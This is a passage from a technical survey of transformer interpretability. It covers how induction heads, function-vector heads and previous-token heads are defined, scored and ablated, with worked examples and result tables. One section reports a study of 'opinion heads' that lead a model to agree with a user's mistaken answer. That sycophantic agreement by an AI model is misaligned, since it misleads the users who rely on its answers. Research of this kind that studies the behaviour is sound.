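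Elhage and colleagues also checked the theory against the weights. If these heads work as described, $W$ should favour matching tokens and the OV circuit should copy, so both should have positive eigenvalues. They computed the eigenvalue score for each matrix and plotted every head with its QK score on one axis and its OV score on the other. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

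### Whether the eigenvalue check is circular

Elhage and colleagues asked whether this result was circular, because they had selected the heads for their high K-composition and the QK axis of the plot describes the same K-composition term. They answered that a large composition need not be positive, and that the selection did not require the OV circuits to be positive either.

Replacing $W_K$ with $-W_K$ leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, so the composition score stays the same. But it reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of $W$, so the positivity score goes from 1 to −1. In the example above, the diagonal entries would become −4, and the head at position 5 would put only 0.5% of its attention on "blue". A researcher selecting heads by composition score would accept this head as readily as the original.

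The correction that Elhage and colleagues later published weakens the answer but doesn't overturn it. To measure K-composition, their software should have computed the norm of $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. Instead, it computed the norm of a product in a different order, such as $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$. The norm of this smaller matrix is large only if the later head's query uses the same directions that the earlier head moves. An induction head needs this because it compares the current token with a token that the earlier head has carried forward. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the mistaken score responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

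The heads in the original diagram had therefore already passed a test for matching like tokens. Reordering the product preserves its non-zero eigenvalues, so apart from the embeddings, the diagram measured the size of a matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues that the later plot checked for sign. The mistaken norm does not measure sign, so the positive QK eigenvalues remain a real finding. But the near-perfect match between "heads that compose" and "induction heads" was partly due to the error. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

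The second half of the answer, about the OV circuits, is weaker evidence than it seems. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model to be copying heads, so four heads drawn at random from it would all be copying heads 42% of the time. The two-layer model may differ, but if copying is that common there, positive OV eigenvalues do little to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

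Olsson and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they scored heads by behaviour first and then compared the scores with the weights. For each head, they computed a version of $W$ for every head in earlier layers, weighted each version by how much that earlier head attended to the previous token, and took the trace of the sum. In small attention-only models, this trace correlated well with the heads' behavioural scores for finding the right token, and the eigenvalue copying score correlated well with the behavioural score for copying. No comparable check exists for their larger models, so they needed a behavioural definition.

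### Scores on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that induction predicts will come next, which they call prefix matching, and its output must raise that token's logit. Random tokens rule out a simpler kind of copying head, which attends to any earlier word that would fit in the next position. Such a head would often be right on ordinary text without detecting a repeated pattern.

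*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the prefix-matching score. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens that appears twice in a row, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)}$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The same token last appeared at position $i-n$, so $i-(n-1)$ is the position just after that.

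In "lamp seven blue lamp seven blue", $n$ is 3, and the sum covers the second half of the sequence:

| Current token | Position it should attend to | Weight from the example head | Weight from a head with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lamp" (4) | "seven" (2) | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| "seven" (5) | "blue" (3) | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| "blue" (6) | "lamp" (4) | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Prefix-matching score | | 0.93 | 0.21 |

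A duplicate-token head, which attends from each token to its own earlier copy, such as from position 5 to position 2, would score close to zero. The uniform head scores 0.21 only because the sequence is so short. On the usual sequence of 50 tokens repeated once, it would score about 0.014.

Olsson and colleagues used a different sequence, with 25 random tokens repeated four times after a start-of-sequence token, and averaged the results over 10 examples. In the third copy, a head has two correct places to attend to, and in the fourth it has three. The paper describes the score as the average of all the relevant attention weights. Read literally, this means that a perfect induction head, which puts all its attention on correct places, would score only 0.5 because it divides that attention among several of them. It would score 1 on the two-copy version, so a cut-off for one version can't simply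 be applied to the other.

The wording of the definition can also mislead anyone trying to reproduce it. In the method description, the head attends to tokens that *preceded* the current token's earlier occurrence. By that rule, the second "seven" should attend to the first "lamp", and the example head would score about 0.02 instead of 0.93. The change log shows that Olsson and colleagues introduced this wording in September 2022 as a correction, although the original wording already matched the [A][B]…[A] rule. Their explanation, that the head attends to the token that induction would predict, is correct.

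Olsson and colleagues computed the logit copying score on 25 random tokens without repetition. They passed the head's output through the unembedding matrix, subtracted the average logit, and set negative values to zero. They then measured the attended token's share of the remaining increase across the tokens in the sequence. Suppose the head attends to "blue", and its output changes the logits by +6 for "blue", +1 for "seven" and −2 for "lamp". The share for "blue" is 6 out of 7, or 86%. Olsson and colleagues rescaled this share to run from −1, when only other tokens gain, to 1, when only the attended token does. They left out the start-of-sequence token by mistake. Many heads attend to that token by default, and some heads that do prefix matching on real text get unusually low scores without it.

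Neither score has a natural cut-off. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, and the separation was sharper in their small models than in their large ones. Tom Lieberum applied the two criteria to public models in a replication published with their paper. He tested the models on a repeated copy of the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards, including L21H20 in GPT-2 XL.

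### Two concepts under one name

A head can pass the behavioural test in full without having the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second way to do induction in GPT-2, a model that adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In the example sequence, an earlier head at position 5 would attend to the first "seven" and copy its position, 2. The induction head would then shift that position forward by one in its query and attend to position 3, the correct token. This uses Q-composition and needs no shifted key.

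Because the two definitions share a name, it is easy to combine claims that rest on different evidence. Researchers have traced how induction heads work in two-layer models. The claim that induction heads are important in large language models, perhaps as the main source of their ability to learn from context, is about heads identified by their behaviour. Someone who combines the two claims may conclude that researchers have traced the mechanism in large models too. But a high behavioural score for a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model doesn't show which earlier heads supply its keys and queries.

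A high score on random tokens is also weak evidence about what a head does on real text. Random tokens have no grammar, meaning or topic, so repetition is almost the only useful pattern in them. A head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may perform simple induction on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test and also help with translation, by attending to the matching place in an earlier sentence in another language.

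In GPT-2 small, four heads (L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9) are in the top 10% of the model's 144 heads on both prefix matching and copying. By the behavioural definition, all four are reasonable candidates for the label "induction head". Wang and colleagues, however, gave them two different roles in the IOI task. L9H6 and L9H9 are two of the three name movers. L5H5 and L6H9 work earlier, at the second mention of the repeated name, and their output passes through another group of heads that helps steer the name movers away from that name.

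The copying score doesn't show this difference because it measures a head's direct effect on the logits, while L5H5 and L6H9 influence the answer to an IOI sentence mostly through other heads. The scores can also miss heads that depend heavily on distant text. Some heads in GPT-2 small score low as induction heads, yet the model predicts later tokens less well when those heads receive unrelated text in place of the distant text. It is unclear what these heads do.

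There is some evidence that the behaviour carries over to real text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* used synthetic sequences to select four induction heads in OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It then removed them and tested the model on web text, at positions where the correct next token had already appeared. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as after removing random heads from the same layers. The selected heads clearly help the model reuse earlier tokens. But the test included any repeated token, even if a different token came before it each time, so it doesn't establish that the heads were following the induction rule.

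### How much the two-head account explains

Causal scrubbing tests how complete such an account is. Researchers replace every input that the account treats as unimportant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account is complete, the model should predict the next token as well as before.

Researchers applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, similar to those in which Elhage and colleagues had worked out the mechanism. They identified L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads from their attention patterns and tested the model on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when both heads received an unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and they scored each account by the percentage of that contribution the model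 kept.

In the simplest account, given in the numbered steps above, queries and values come from the token embeddings, and keys come from the previous-token head. The researchers tested each of these three claims alone, then all three together, and added detail when the account fell short.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, with keys from the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
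| Also the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the actual attention of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but with those three heads always attending to the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

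The simplest account preserves only 35% of the heads' contribution. Its weakest part is the claim about queries, which had seemed the most straightforward. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which changes its representation before the induction head reads it. The induction heads also appear to match more than one token at a time, as in [X][A][B]…[X][A].

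In every row, the combined figure is within about two points of the product of the three separate ones. For example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The gaps in the account of queries, keys and values therefore seem to lower the score more or less independently, and three claims that each look tolerable can together make a poor explanation. Because the percentages are averages, improvements on some examples can hide failures on others. The percentages can also go above 100% or below zero.

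None of this casts doubt on the heads' behaviour or on the importance of the previous-token head, which is still the main source of the keys. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests the same dependence in a larger model. When it removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, none of them on its list of induction heads, the model's accuracy on synthetic induction fell from 4.05% to zero. The comparison with random heads is less convincing because the controls were probably not matched to the previous-token heads. In all three models tested, the paper gives the same control results for this experiment as for the removal of the induction heads, although the two sets of heads differ in size and come from different layers.

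### How the list changes with the cut-off

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* scores heads by a ratio it calls selectivity. Each test sequence has 256 tokens, with a random pair A B somewhere inside and A again at the end. The printed formula divides a head's attention to B by the attention each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly, so the ratio can't exceed 255. Yet the paper reports a selectivity of 681 for one induction head and nearly 100 million for a previous-token head. The calculation must have used a different baseline, most likely the head's average attention to the other positions, which the paper uses explicitly in another experiment. With that baseline, a head needs about 16% of its attention on B to reach the cut-off of 50.

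The paper lists all heads above a cut-off, removes them together, and counts how often the model still predicts B. The table gives the paper's percentages as numbers of correct answers out of 2,000 sequences.

| Model | Selectivity cut-off | Heads removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | – | 0 | 74 |
| | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| | 50 | 11 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | – | 0 | 81 |
| | 50 | 3 | 5 |
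| | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | – | 0 | 20 |
| | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMoE | – | 0 | 96 |
| | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| | 30 | 4 | 0 |

Cut-offs of 30 and 50 give the same list of heads for OLMoE. For Pythia 1B, lowering the cut-off from 50 to 10 expands the list from 3 heads to 11. Two teams that made the same measurement on Pythia with those two cut-offs would produce lists with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.27, even though one list contains the other. The three Pythia heads that score between 30 and 50 mostly attend to the first token but also do some induction.

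In Pythia 410M, many heads can contribute to the same task. Removing an earlier selection of three heads left 17 correct answers, and the number fell to zero only when all eleven were removed. One of the eleven, L11H14, attends more selectively to the first token than to B, so it would not count as an induction head if each head were given only its highest-scoring label. But removing it alone halved the model's accuracy.

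The cut-off of 50 was chosen on Pythia 410M because removing the listed heads at that level eliminated induction. The zero in that model's row therefore can't count as evidence for the cut-off. The other three models are a fair test, since the cut-off was fixed before it was applied to them. It captured 94% or more of the largest effect in each.

These models rarely solve the task, so the accuracies rest on few correct answers, only 20 for OLMo 1B. Results from the random controls also vary widely. In Pythia 1B, removing 11 random heads from the same layers as the heads in the longest list once raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random draws gave between 0.65% and 28.30%, and the paper found no explanation. Removing the listed heads left accuracy lower than any of these draws did, but the 0.65% draw came close. In OLMoE, removing four random heads from the same layers left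 only 26 of the 96 correct answers, which means much of the loss there was not specific to the induction heads.

Within one training run, the list can be very stable. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads, and no others, were above the cut-off of 50 at the end of both stages.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a relative cut-off, the 95th percentile, for both prefix matching and copying. The same number of heads therefore exceed each threshold, however strong or weak their induction is. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seven heads passed both thresholds, and two or three would have done so by chance if prefix matching and copying were unrelated.

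The overlap is smaller than one might expect, because this study's copying score is partly a test of attention. It measures how much a head raises the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens, compared with 512 random tokens from outside the sequence. A head that attends to the wrong place will usually score poorly, however well it copies. Olsson and colleagues' version avoids this by checking the logit of whichever token the head attends to. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found copying and prefix-matching scores so highly correlated in its models that it reports mainly prefix matching. Doing the same in Llama would have produced a very different list of heads.

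The sycophancy study used these criteria to check whether ordinary induction heads could explain its main result. It had used activation patching to find ten "opinion heads", which carry a user's mistaken opinion to the end of the prompt and lead the model to agree with it. In the prompts, the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply begins "I believe the answer is (". This fits the pattern [A][B]…[A], so an ordinary induction head would complete it with "B". None of the ten heads met both criteria, and their copying scores were all close to zero.

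Low copying scores would be expected even if the opinion heads did a form of induction, because the score only measures direct effects on the logits and these heads, like L5H5 and L6H9 in GPT-2 small, act through later heads. In a second experiment, the user described the wrong answer without using its letter or any of its words, for example "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so there was no token to copy. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before, which is stronger evidence against induction.

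## Induction heads and function-vector heads as rival explanations of in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier text in the prompt, without changing its weights. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models.

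If induction heads drive in-context learning, the prefix-matching score should help identify the heads responsible, even though it is measured on random tokens. Removing the highest-scoring heads should then make a model much worse at learning from examples. Later experiments have only partly confirmed this, and other researchers have since found a rival group, function-vector heads, whose removal usually does more damage.

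### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models' predictions improve as a text goes on. They averaged each model's loss at each position over 10,000 passages of 512 tokens, then compared the loss at token 500 with the loss at token 50. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this measure the token-loss difference and compute it as $L_{50} - L_{500}$, so a higher number means the model gains more from context.

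Most other researchers measure few-shot accuracy. They give the model several example input-output pairs for a task, followed by an input without its output, and count how often it gives the right answer.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Any use of earlier text, such as repeating a character's surname, lowers the loss at token 500. But repetition can't produce "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls a task extractive if its answer is in the prompt and abstractive if it isn't.

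### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues examined snapshots of models throughout training. Induction heads formed within a short window early in training, and the token-loss difference improved sharply in the same window. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models made the token-loss difference worse. In the smeared-key experiment, a change that lets a one-layer model do induction also produced the abrupt improvement.

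The coincidence in time is weaker evidence for large models, where other abilities may develop in the same window. The token-loss difference is also a problematic measure because it improves when a model copies repeated text, which is what induction heads do. Induction heads and the score could therefore rise together even if the heads did nothing for tasks like naming capitals.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that in 31.7% of positions in ordinary training text, the current token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context window, so an induction head could have predicted the current token by copying. When they recomputed the token-loss difference using only positions where such copying fails, the sudden improvement disappeared. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues saw is therefore good evidence only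 that models learn to copy at that moment.

### The function-vector criterion

A function-vector head is supposed to carry a description of the task from the examples to the end of the prompt, where the model needs it. Todd and colleagues gave each head a score by activation patching:

1. Take prompts that illustrate one task correctly, such as country to capital, and average the head's output at the final token.
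2. Take another prompt for the same task and shuffle its answers, so that the examples no longer illustrate anything: "Greece: Beijing, China: Lima, Egypt:".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but put the average from step 1 in place of the head's own output. Record how much the probability of "Cairo" rises.
4. Average the rise over many prompts and tasks.

For head $h$, task $t$ and a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$, the quantity in step 3 is

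$$f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$ and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output. If the probability of "Cairo" goes from 0.20 to 0.26, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Because of step 4, a head that is vital for one task and useless for the rest gets a low score.

As with induction heads, the score has no natural cut-off. Todd and colleagues took the top 10 of 448 heads in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and the top 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in each case. They added the selected heads' average outputs for a task and called the sum a function vector.

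They then tested whether adding the sum to the residual stream, about a third of the way through the layers, could make a model do the task without examples. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%, counting only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead raised its accuracy only to 9.5%. The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

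This is evidence beyond the selection score, which measured heads one at a time and on prompts that still contained examples. Todd and colleagues also noticed that the selected heads attend mainly to the example outputs, much as induction heads would. But some of them did not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### Removing each set of heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head a score for each type and took the top 2% on each score. In seven models the two lists had no heads in common, and in the other five they shared 5 to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list would have about 20 heads, so that overlap would be one to three heads.

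The two scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the typical induction head ranked about as high for function-vector score. A researcher who selects heads by prefix matching will therefore select some with high function-vector scores too.

Yin and Steinhardt next removed between 1 and 20% of the heads, by replacing their outputs with their averages, and measured few-shot accuracy. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. To test whether the heads shared by both groups caused these drops, they repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more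 than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

By the token-loss difference, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Olsson and colleagues' claim is therefore best supported by the measure they used themselves.

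The few-shot comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the prefix-matching score is computed on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. The ablations also test whether the heads are necessary for few-shot answers, while the score tests whether they are sufficient. The result for induction heads doesn't have this problem. In the larger models, a high prefix-matching score predicted almost nothing about few-shot accuracy once heads that counted as both types were excluded.

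### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had early induction scores comparable to the high scores of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

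Yin and Steinhardt favour the interpretation that induction is an early stage from which some heads develop a more effective mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy, which is hard to explain if induction accounts for much of their usefulness.

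Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before step 16,000. Function-vector heads may contribute the most to few-shot accuracy in the finished model without having caused the first gains.

### Why other ablations favour induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching, replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average outputs, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

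Their main tasks used meaningless labels. In the repetition task, the label is "Foo" for letter sequences such as "X H X H" and "Bar" for random sequences. In the word-pair tasks, the label depends on the categories of the two words, for example "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
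|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four, so Llama did barely better than guessing on repetition after losing 3% of its heads. The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads took away 63.8% of the benefit of ten examples, while removing random heads took away 11.8%.

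These results don't contradict those of Yin and Steinhardt, who also found that removing induction heads does more harm than removing random ones when nothing controls for the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap or remove function-vector heads for comparison. The top 1% in Llama is only about ten heads, so two or three that also carry function vectors could account for much of the harm. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning.

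They also ran a finer test, but it does not rule out the overlap. They kept the selected heads and blocked only each head's attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one earlier in the prompt. Llama's accuracy on repetition fell to 65.3% with 1% of heads blocked and to 58.7% with 3%, nearly as low as with full removal. At the end of the prompt, the blocked tokens include the examples' labels, which function-vector heads mostly attend to, so the block would disable a function-vector head as well.

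The choice of task probably also matters. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right label nearly always appears among the examples, so a head can solve the problem by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt took from Todd and colleagues require an answer that is absent from the prompt. Induction heads should matter most where the answer can be copied or the pattern is artificial. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

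Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with the function-vector heads left in place would show how much of the damage comes from the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, and how much from the tasks.

### What the heads carry

Other work suggests that neither label describes a single kind of head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues divide induction heads into token induction heads, which copy text exactly, and concept induction heads, which copy whole words by their meaning. In the Llama-2-7b ablations described earlier, exact copying depended on the token induction heads and translation on the concept induction heads. A prefix-matching score based on random tokens is suited to finding token induction heads, so we would expect the heads it selects to matter little for translation.

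*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that have the structure of induction heads but don't copy. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model continues the pattern. Certain heads detect the discrepancy in the earlier examples and write "add one" at the next equals sign, with each head contributing a different piece of the function. These heads attend to earlier examples like induction heads and output a task like function-vector heads, so the two categories can overlap even as descriptions.

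The function-vector label is also uncertain, because these heads may represent the task in a particular format rather than the task itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using four models and seven relations, such as antonym and cause to effect. They presented each relation as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples involving another language, and multiple-choice questions, with 50 prompts for each relation in each format.

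They ranked the heads in two ways. One ranking used Todd and colleagues' causal score, averaged over all three formats. The other used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of the 1,050 prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table that had a one for each pair that shared a relation and a zero for every other pair. A head scores well on this measure if its outputs for "antonym" prompts are similar across formats.

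The two rankings had few heads in common. The last column shows the overlap that two random sets of 100 would have.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top 100 still overlap about three to seven times as much as they would by chance. As with induction and function-vector heads, the lists mostly differ but the scores are related.

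The causal heads were sensitive to format. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts pointed in nearly unrelated directions to those from multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues added the vectors to Llama 3.1 70B as it read a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". Without an added vector, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. A function vector from English open-ended prompts raised this by 56 percentage points. A function vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts begin with one. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice prompts.

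Todd and colleagues reported that function vectors work across formats, but their 20 alternative templates varied only the wording and punctuation around open-ended examples, so both findings can be right.

The format-independent heads are not a better explanation of in-context learning. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no sign of the task, and patching between formats still identified the function-vector heads. A head can represent a relation in the most general way yet contribute little to the answer, so a search for heads that "encode antonyms" gives a different list from a search for heads that produce them.

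### Changing the copying signal during training

Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not whether a model needs induction heads to develop other kinds of in-context learning. Two groups have tried to answer that question by making copying more or less useful during training.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appears twice in a row. A snippet preceded half the passages at the start of training and none at the end. Every model of a given size had the same computing budget, so the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

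In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network and slightly increased their number. Accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also worse with the snippets at every size. At 1 billion parameters, it was 14.9 with the snippets and 14.1 without them.

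Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening the signs of induction doesn't make a model rely on it. Their evidence comes from the smaller models. But at 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had higher early peaks in induction score and 12 heads with positive scores, against 6 in the other model. It also did better on the tasks, as Olsson and colleagues would have predicted.

Their ablations are suggestive but noisy. Removing the best induction head in each layer lowered accuracy on Todd and colleagues' tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model at 1 billion parameters, and by 14.5% in the model trained with repeated snippets. Removing random heads lowered accuracy by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. In the smallest natural-text model, however, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17.0%, a change almost as large as the 22.6% loss from removing induction heads. None of these comparisons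 controlled for function-vector scores.

Şahin and colleagues developed Hapax, a training method that makes copying less useful to a model. The model reads ordinary text, but the training loss excludes the 31.7% of positions that an induction head could predict, so the model gets no reward for copying there. They trained two models, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 heads, one normally and one with Hapax.

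| | Standard training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 | 1 |
| Choosing the first of three listed items | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average over 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Hapax reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 66%. Ignoring the same number of positions at random did not have this effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 13.3% with Hapax, 93.5% with random positions ignored and 93.7% with standard training. Yet the Hapax model learned abstractive tasks about as well as the standard model, and at about the same time. Function-vector heads still developed and mattered for those tasks. Two more pairs of runs from other seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

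The last row of the table makes Hapax look better than it should because some of the tasks have very few possible answers. Sentiment classification has only two, so when the right one is kept out of the examples, every example has the wrong one. The standard model's accuracy on that task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, more because it copies labels than because it can't judge sentiment. Tasks with many possible answers give a fairer comparison. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, the standard model scored 30.3% and the Hapax model about 40%, whether or not the answer could appear in the examples. On translation, the scores were 4.3% and 6.1%.

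These results count against the idea that function-vector heads can only develop out of a burst of induction heads. They don't rule out a smaller contribution from induction heads, because Hapax left some copying and at least one strong prefix-matching head in place. A stricter version, which also ignored positions that near-identical tokens could predict, cut copying by 89%. It also lowered the average on abstractive tasks with the answer kept out to 12.8%, below the standard model's 15.1%. But it ignored more than half of the training text, so it probably removed other useful signals.

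Şahin and colleagues had first tried to suppress copying by penalising the prefix-matching score directly. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model learned to score low on those sequences but kept doing induction in natural text. When they computed it on the training text, the score fell everywhere, but the model still repeated random sequences correctly. It had learned to attend one position away from the one the score measures. Heads could also score high without copying. In the Hapax model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the standard model. Crosbie and Shutova selected their heads by prefix matching alone because they considered it specific enough to identify induction heads. That may be a reasonable shortcut in an ordinary model, but a change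 in training made it unreliable.

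## Previous-token heads across repeated training runs

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. This is one of the simplest roles, and induction heads usually depend on such a head for their keys, so nearly every trained language model should have one. Previous-token heads are therefore a good test case for what it means for two networks to contain the same head.

A head's number within its layer doesn't help match heads across training runs, because swapping all the weights of L3H1 and L3H2 doesn't change what the network computes. The layer number is informative, because a head in layer 4 can use layer 3's output but not the other way round.

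### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains have the same cells. They match cells across brains by properties such as gene expression, connections and timing of activity. That practice inspired Trott's five properties for matching heads.

| Kind of correspondence | Example of a match |
|---|---|
| Function | Removing the head damages the same behaviour in both networks |
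| Position | Both heads are halfway through their network's layers |
| Development | Both heads form after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation to other heads | Both heads supply the keys of an induction head |
| Region of weight space | Both heads have OV matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues |

Trott considers induction heads promising candidates for a general finding because they tend to match on the first four. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plainer account of the same work, Trott knew of no test of the fifth for them. The weight score in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* has since provided a first step toward one.

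### When previous-token heads form

Trott tested when previous-token heads develop and where they are positioned in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each size with different seeds. The runs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which also varied the order of the training data. Any agreement in timing across runs is therefore unlikely to result from training on the same texts at the same point.

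Trott gave each model ten English stories of about 1,000 words, from the Natural Stories Corpus, at sixteen checkpoints in its training. A head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is its average attention to the preceding token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

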